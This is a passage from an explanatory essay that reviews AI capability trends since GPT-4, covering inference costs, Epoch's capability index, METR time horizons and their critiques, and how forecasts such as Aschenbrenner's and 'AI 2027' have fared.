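The 10,000-fold figure is based on a few points read from unlabelled charts, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out. The slope also depends on the training method. In an experiment from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), an improved method raised scores more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a common method, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the 10,000-fold figure to 100-fold, the same as for thinking.

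It is also hard to tell from public models how much of a gain came from training and how much from thinking. In 2025, Epoch tried to separate the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with its thinking mode on or off, and found a roughly even split. But even with the mode off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so thinking's share was probably larger, as Ord maintains. The comparison also assumes that the two models differ only in reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Similarly, other changes may have contributed to the difference Ord found between o3 and GPT-5.

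Rising costs per task can be misleading too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that newer models take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. A model that does ten hours of work for ten times the price of one hour has not become less economical. The better measure is the model's cost as a share of what a person would charge. Redwood suspects that this share stayed about the same for most of the progress in 2025, but the numbers in its charts are invented for illustration. In a later essay, listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggests that the cost of running agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

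The cost of a given ability falls quickly. Developers can train a smaller model on the reasoning of a larger one, or teach a model to reach the same answer in fewer steps. Ord's report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), allows for this and distinguishes between the computing power used to serve customers and that used to train a laboratory's next model. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was about two thirds lower.

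Continued for a year, that would be a fivefold fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall a year, and cheaper hardware and competition for the rest. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The real decline may be slower, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

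The fall in cost that OpenAI reported from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra continues the trend. Ord was right that longer thinking costs money at every use, but the price of any particular ability soon falls.

Ord's conclusion that longer thinking was the only remaining way to improve models has held up less well. OpenAI returned to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6 Astra, and better pretraining methods also lowered its models' loss in 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including reinforcement learning, so they improved without the enormous increases in training compute that Ord's curve would require. That total excludes the computing power the models use to answer, and Anthropic has not said how much of their improvement depends on it.

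## Has progress since GPT-4 been smooth, slower or faster?

Progress has sped up, at least on tasks whose answers a program can check. The speedup began around the time of the first reasoning models in late 2024. Since then, gains have been spread across releases a few months apart, so a GPT with a new whole number in its name no longer stands out much from the model just before it. Researchers have far fewer measurements of work that is harder to grade, and models do worse on it.

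### Comparing generations

Few tests are suitable for comparing GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, because by the time GPT-5 came out, models had nearly solved most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 had scored well enough for a useful comparison. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam questions and 67% on the HumanEval programming tasks. OpenAI's o3 later scored 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval. Even a much better model could add only a few points to the o3 and o4-mini scores.

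Epoch AI therefore judged each model on benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and that its predecessor struggled with, counting the percentage points gained. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 improved dramatically on their predecessors, but almost any successor will look good on tests chosen because the older model did badly on them. Percentage points are also an uneven measure, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. The comparison probably understates GPT-5's gain, because Epoch had no scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the newer tests and used later versions instead.

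GPT-6 Astra can look like a leap on some tests and a small step on others. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scored it 61 on a broad index of intelligence, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. The company's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by two points on a coding index while using a third of the tokens. It was also faster on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

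Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on the software that connects it to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard software of the foundation that runs the test and 99.9% with an adapter for the model's provider, according to EconoTimes (2026). A chart that mixed scores from the two setups would show a jump or a stall that had nothing to do with the model.

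### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, avoids the problem of worn-out tests by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets two, one for its difficulty and one for its slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

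score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope were 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty would score 73%, one 20 points above 88%, and one 30 points above 95%. A fitting program searches for the numbers that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra can be compared on one scale without any useful test in common, because models released between them were evaluated on some of the older tests and some of the newer ones.

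The size of a point is a convention, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on Epoch AI's scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored only four points above its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but 16 above GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier. The gain since GPT-5 is equivalent to about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

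Lee also gives separate indices for maths and software engineering, which show differences between fields that a single number doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Epoch fits all the scores together, so new results also shift those of older models. In November, it put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, a gap of five points. Using Astra's September score of 166 instead would make the gap eight points.

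### Measuring difficulty in hours

A point on the ECI means nothing outside the index. METR, the AI evaluator, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a model's time horizon:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. It averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task.
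2. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for running code and reading files, attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and people review any attempt that looks like cheating.
3. A fitting program draws an S-shaped curve through the agent's success rates, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

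The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and k = 1, the agent would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and got mixed results across repeated attempts at the rest.

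### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year (2^(12/7)). The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without any very large jump, even though developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4.

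In January 2026, METR replaced some of the tasks and increased their number from 170 to 228. With the new tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, down from 165. The long-run estimate did not change, but METR had not re-tested any model from before 2023.

| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
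| January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | latest trend | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals. For the 131-day estimate, they correspond to growth of between 4.8-fold and 10.6-fold a year.

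The January revision also changes the comparison between generations. Using the older figures, Epoch AI calculated that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On the new tasks, the original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 61-fold. If GPT-3's horizon stayed the same, the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would shrink to about 23-fold, so the change in tasks would be enough to reverse which increase is larger.

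By spring 2026, the tasks were too easy for the leading models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, uses new, harder tasks. It finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour, which would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026 at seven months per doubling.

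The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than January's 89-day estimate for models since 2024. This doesn't prove a slowdown, because the sets of tasks and models differ, but METR's successive estimates also don't show doubling times that keep getting shorter.

### Testing for acceleration

People can easily see a bend in a chart with a few dozen points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a stricter test, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted them only to models released before a cut-off date, checked how well they predicted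 the results of models from the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, a single straight line fit the data clearly worse than some alternatives. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This result held under four ways of choosing which models to include.

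This is good evidence that progress sped up once, in 2024. It is weaker evidence that progress keeps accelerating, because the best-performing pair of lines shows a faster but steady rate. Several continuously upward-bending curves did about as well on any one measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate of growth.

Reasoning models brought more reinforcement learning, longer thinking and written-out reasoning within the same few months. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured time horizons for models that had to answer without written reasoning. These horizons have doubled only about once a year, a slower trend which suggests that the written reasoning matters a good deal.

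WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained them. But the index covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that did accelerate rely mainly on programming and maths. Automatic marking makes these subjects easy to test, so most benchmarks with a long history come from them. It also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. The best-measured skills are therefore the ones developers can train most directly, so average progress across all kinds of work is probably slower.

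The limited evidence from other work points the same way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at those requiring judgement than at coding. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave some of Epoch's own tasks to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI, and both fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

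### Capability has no natural unit

All these trends show the pace of progress only if equal distances on the vertical axis stand for equal amounts of progress, which may not be true of test scores. A model that beats another on a good test is probably better, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much better. For example, a model might go from useless to useful at some job after gaining a few points, then get no more useful over the next twenty.

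Whether progress appears to accelerate depends partly on the scale. Stretching the upper part of an axis turns a straight line into an upward curve without changing the order of the models. METR's data would curve sharply upward on a linear axis in hours, but they form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis.

METR's measure has the advantage of being in hours, which mean something outside the test. An agent that can do day-long tasks can take over more of a programmer's work than one limited to hour-long tasks, whatever the shape of the curve. But a tenfold increase in the horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were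 hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

The best models crossed much of that easy range in 2024. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of five or six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025. The 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 is probably partly due to this, but the growth from one hour to 27 hours is not, because all of it was beyond the easy range.

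### Test tasks are cleaner than real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite measure of success. A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and none of the tasks involves working with other people or agents. In METR's original study, which covered models up to early 2025, no model solved more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks that take people at least a minute. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, that this should have been the main result because those tasks are the closest to real work.

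METR accepts much of this criticism. It compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. But it argues that the trend does not depend on the level. A follow-up study of other fields found similar exponential growth from very different starting points.

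In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons projected from the METR chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and estimates that the projections are 33 to 41 times too high at an 80% success rate.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that supplied most of the original set, and found that 11 had solutions on the public web. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks covered one important range of a few hours. Most were of familiar kinds, such as cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, so a developer could buy or generate practice material for them. The paper's argument doesn't depend on cheating, because companies have good commercial reasons to train models in those skills anyway. The resulting improvement would be real, but narrower than the chart suggests.

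### How good are the human times?

The task lengths on the vertical axis depend on timings of a fairly small number of people. METR's original study used 286 successful timings for 97 of its tasks, about three per task, and recruited people mainly through its staff's professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On a few problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people METR hired to be timed. Witkin concludes that the horizons are much too long.

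If every timing were too long by the same factor, the whole line would move down but the doubling time would not change. Witkin replies that the error probably grows with the length of the task, because expertise saves little time on a one-minute job and a lot on a long one. That would make the true growth slower.

As a rough calculation, suppose experts are no faster than METR's contractors on one-minute tasks but five times as fast on ten-hour tasks, with their advantage growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. The 3.6-month doubling time would then become about 4.8 months, and growth would fall from tenfold a year to between five- and sixfold. But the original seven-month doubling time would also lengthen, to a little over nine months. This kind of error makes progress look faster than it is at every date, so it can't explain why the pace has increased.

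*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, tested how several other errors affect the trend. METR treats the time a human takes on each task as exactly known, even if it is an average of two or three people or a guess. The reanalysis carried that uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a change of up to 10% either way would put growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold a year.

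The horizons were less stable. Including the uncertainty in how long people take widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the timings were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked for the data. If METR did, its times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and true growth has been faster than measured. Witkin's concern is about an error in the opposite direction, so the two could partly cancel out.

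### The shortage of long tasks

The most recent horizons are the least certain, because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the November set are also estimates.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once, so the tasks gave very little indication of its limit. Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless took the result as clear evidence of rapid progress.

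When the horizon is this uncertain, METR has to rely on other evidence. In its pre-release review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one demanding task, a budget version of a contest to train a small GPT model quickly.

Longer tasks may not solve the problem, because a time horizon becomes less clearly defined as tasks grow. One person has to keep a one-hour bug in mind from start to finish, but a month of software work can usually be split among several people working at once, and projects lasting years almost always can. METR excludes work that splits trivially, such as a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, but most large projects can be only partly divided. Cotra argues that if agents can divide a project well and keep good records, a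 model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size. She doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

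## How well have forecasts based on these trends done?

People who extended the trends have done better since GPT-4 than people who expected progress to stop, though many in the first group were wrong about what would drive it. The largest training runs were smaller and much cheaper than some had expected, and better methods made up for the difference. Several of the best-known forecasts concern 2027 or later, so nobody can fully score them yet.

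### Aschenbrenner's sum

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner added up orders of magnitude to forecast a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to think. He counted these gains separately because they are hard to convert into compute.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Forecast, GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Estimate for late 2026 |
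|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2, possibly 3 | 1.3 to 1.8 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Better methods | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 | 1.6 to 3.5 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 | about 3 to 5 |

The last column compounds the estimated gains from better methods, which range from 2.8-fold to tenfold a year, over three and a half years. The tenfold estimate includes gains from post-training, some of which Aschenbrenner would have counted as unhobbling.

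His central estimates for the two parts are two orders of magnitude each, which makes four in total. His headline figure of 100,000-fold growth is five orders of magnitude. To reach it, a developer would also need a training cluster costing over $100 billion, which he described only as plausible.

Aschenbrenner was nearly right about OpenAI's compute. He forecast growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which comes to about 56 times GPT-4's compute by September 2026, near the top of the estimated range for Astra. But Anthropic kept up with OpenAI while training most of its 2026 models with less than five times GPT-4's compute. Aschenbrenner had expected compute and methods to contribute about equally, whereas at Anthropic methods seem to have contributed most of the gains.

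### Do equal steps in compute bring equal gains?

Aschenbrenner's sum works only if equal steps in effective compute bring equal steps in ability. The gains shrink with each step when measured by loss, but they have grown when measured by METR's time horizon. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute rose about 70-fold and the horizon rose 23- to 36-fold. Since GPT-4, compute has probably risen less than 70-fold, but the horizon has risen about 460-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 27 hours, although METR used different tasks for the two figures. Part of that growth was easy because it covered a range of task lengths over which Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI.

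The premise is difficult to test because a forecaster can always credit better methods when a model does better than its training compute suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that effective compute can't be defined without some measure of capability. Only separate measurements of efficiency could refute the premise, and estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

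The comparison with schoolchildren doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows whether the gap in ability between a preschooler and a high-school student is the same size as the gap between a high-school student and an expert.

### What Aschenbrenner got right

Aschenbrenner's best prediction was about unhobbling. In June 2024, he wrote that models could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of a person's thought. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan, notice mistakes and work for much longer. OpenAI introduced o1 three months later. He also correctly expected chatbots to become agents that operate a computer, although the leading models still fall short of the "drop-in remote worker" he described.

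Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a favourable verdict by Stephen Witt in the New Yorker. Witt says four of Aschenbrenner's predictions came true: AI spending to rival the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. The last is the hardest to check, because the answer depends on which tasks one picks.

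Aschenbrenner's main prediction, that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, has a year to run. He now manages an investment fund and has told its investors to expect "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). That fits his original schedule, in which automated researchers would quickly take AI well beyond human level. Although he forecast the technology well, his fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026.

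### What GPT-6 was supposed to cost

Scott Alexander extrapolated a different trend, the cost of training GPT models, in the February 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*. He put the cost at $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, and for GPT-5 he used a $2.5 billion estimate that he called extremely unreliable. By these figures, each model cost 25 to 100 times as much as the last. Using a factor of 30, he got $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. GPT-6 would also need more text than exists and about 10 gigawatts of power for six months, half the output of the world's largest power plant.

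GPT-6 Astra cost far less than that. Running 100,000 chips for three months takes about 220 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to around $650 million, less than a hundredth of Alexander's figure. The chips would have drawn roughly a quarter of a gigawatt.

Most of the error comes from matching models by name instead of by scale. Alexander warned that OpenAI might call a model GPT-6 before it was a full generation ahead, and said his numbers were for models separated by the same gap as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Two such gaps, each a 30-fold increase, would multiply GPT-4's compute by 900. Astra used perhaps 40 times GPT-4's compute, which makes it closer in scale to his GPT-5, and it cost about a quarter of what he expected even for that model.

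Alexander was also wrong about how a disappointing model would affect investment. He argued that if GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement, nobody would pay for the next generation. Many people did see GPT-5 as a flop, but investment continued because agents began to sell. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 at an annual rate of $47 billion and the industry's capital spending for the year at perhaps $600 billion. Most of that spending went to things other than one giant training run. Alexander had described this outcome too. He wrote that without a single huge investment, companies would make "a lot of GPT-5.1s and GPT-5.2s" before somebody risked one, a process he expected to take decades.

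### Predictions of a wall

Some observers declared that progress had stalled during the quiet year after GPT-4, and more did so after GPT-5. Aschenbrenner thought the first group was underestimating progress, as others had before. His example was MATH, a set of competition problems published in 2021, when the best models solved about 5%. Its creators wrote that just enlarging models would be impractical if the trend continued, and that strong results would need new algorithms. A year later the best models solved 50%, and by 2024 they solved over 90%.

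The better-known doubts of 2025 were more about missing abilities than computing power. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued on his podcast's website that language models were hard to use for ordinary human-like work, chiefly because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer."

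Wiblin, who recounts Karpathy's reversal, had just finished a video explaining why expectations had cooled. He calls it perhaps the worst-timed thing he has published. He attributes the change mostly to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. As far as he could see, the model overcame none of the supposed obstacles. More training had made mistakes at each step rare enough for an agent to finish a long job, so delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself.

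The sceptics described the agents of mid-2025 fairly accurately, but they wrongly treated a missing human ability as a requirement for useful work. Their argument may hold for messier jobs, since Wiblin notes that agents still struggled to run a small business in July 2026. Ord argued more specifically for a slowdown, predicting that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale, but measurements so far show no slowdown.

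### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought very fast progress was quite possible, perhaps with time horizons of eight hours by the summer. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In August, Greenblatt concluded that the recent speedup might be a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3, and predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

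At Greenblatt's rate of one doubling every 170 days, a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes grows to about 15 hours by November 2026. The result is 24 hours if the starting point is the 3 hours 34 minutes that METR assigned to GPT-5 when it changed its tasks in January. The actual figure is 27 hours, close to Greenblatt's forecast, but the two are based on different sets of tasks. Comparing doubling times is safer, as ErnestScribbler found. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, so Greenblatt's rate was too slow.

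He had said he would change his mind if models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The length of tasks they can do would have to double every 96 days, and he put the chance of this at about 25%. The current doubling time is much closer to 96 days than to 170.

### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours, and she raised that slightly in case progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra had dropped her forecast as much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

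With a few weeks left, Cotra's January forecast looks more accurate than her March one. Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours for the best public models. The January forecast may look better than it should, because METR replaced its tasks with harder ones. The starting point of the March forecast was also very uncertain. At METR's latest doubling time, a true horizon of 12 hours in February would have grown to about 75 hours by late November, while one of 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, would have grown to 33. Cotra may therefore have been right that the old trend was too slow, but may have relied too much on one noisy result.

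Her other January forecasts were mostly too low. She expected a top ECI of 169 by the end of the year, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. She thought AI would probably not be able to write a paper from scratch in 2026 that a leading mathematics journal could publish, but by July an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

### "AI 2027"

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and Alexander helped write the story. The story relied on a model that extrapolated METR's time horizons along a curve that bends upward even on a logarithmic scale.

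In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. Others on the team had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked the early targets.

| Prediction for 2025 | Target | Result |
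|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | 1.0 times the pace | 0.66 times |
| 80% time horizon, against the model itself | 1.0 times the pace | 1.04 times |

The last two rows differ because the published graph contained an error. Readers had noticed that actual results were far below its line. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed out that the line reached four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes.

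Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this average relied on benchmarks and data centres, and that AI had sped up software research by only 17% of what the story predicted. A reply pointed to revenue, which had since overtaken the prediction. By August 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. It also conceded a clear miss in the story's section for mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects into a national effort.

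### Dates that moved out and back

For a while, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term marks the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, he moved his median to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

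That summer, the team added two methods to the time-horizon one, extrapolating revenue and the speedup that engineers get from AI. The speedup method assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo assumed a speedup of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20 for the automated coder. The speedup minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. Kokotajlo took some confidence from the fact that all three methods gave similar answers, though the same people had chosen the inputs for each and acknowledged that they might have leaned towards the dates they already believed.

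Less than three months later, the forecast dates moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

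The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which the forecasters calculated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. In the "AI 2027" story, it comes five months later, so the measure that had lagged furthest behind the story was now ahead of it.

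Lifland and colleagues then tried several new extrapolations, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these rely on the same estimate from METR, so they do not provide independent confirmation. METR would not be surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

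Anthropic's forecast was even earlier. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a March 2025 statement to the US government in which Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right about the likely dates, Anthropic's forecast was probably too early, but by less than most critics thought in 2025.

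### Where the errors came from

Forecasters in 2025 tended to overestimate benchmark scores and underestimate revenue. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Cotra made both mistakes in the same survey. A few extra points on a benchmark can make an agent reliable enough to buy, so a forecaster can slightly overestimate the score and still miss most of the commercial effect.

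Forecasts based on time horizons depended heavily on how much weight they gave the most recent models. Greenblatt and Cotra predicted growth fairly close to the long-run rate, which was too slow once reasoning models had changed the trend. The published "AI 2027" curve bent upward too early. A steady exponential, faster than the long-run rate, fit METR's data better than either forecast, but that was hard to know in 2025, when there were only a handful of reasoning models to go on.

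Several people also changed their views sharply after one release or report. They expected slower progress after GPT-5, then faster progress within six months, after Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the ECI rose at a fairly steady rate throughout. The November 2026 update is another large revision based mainly on one source, METR's report. But unlike a new benchmark score, that report concerns how fast AI is improving AI, which a forecast based on past trends would miss until the trend itself began to change.

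## Why might AI that helps build AI speed up progress?

AI research consists largely of thinking, writing code and running experiments on computers, and each generation of AI can do more of this work. If better AI does more and better research, and that research produces better AI, each improvement helps bring about the next. How far this can go depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on how much the research relies on things software cannot supply, such as chips for experiments.

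### Good's argument and its modern form

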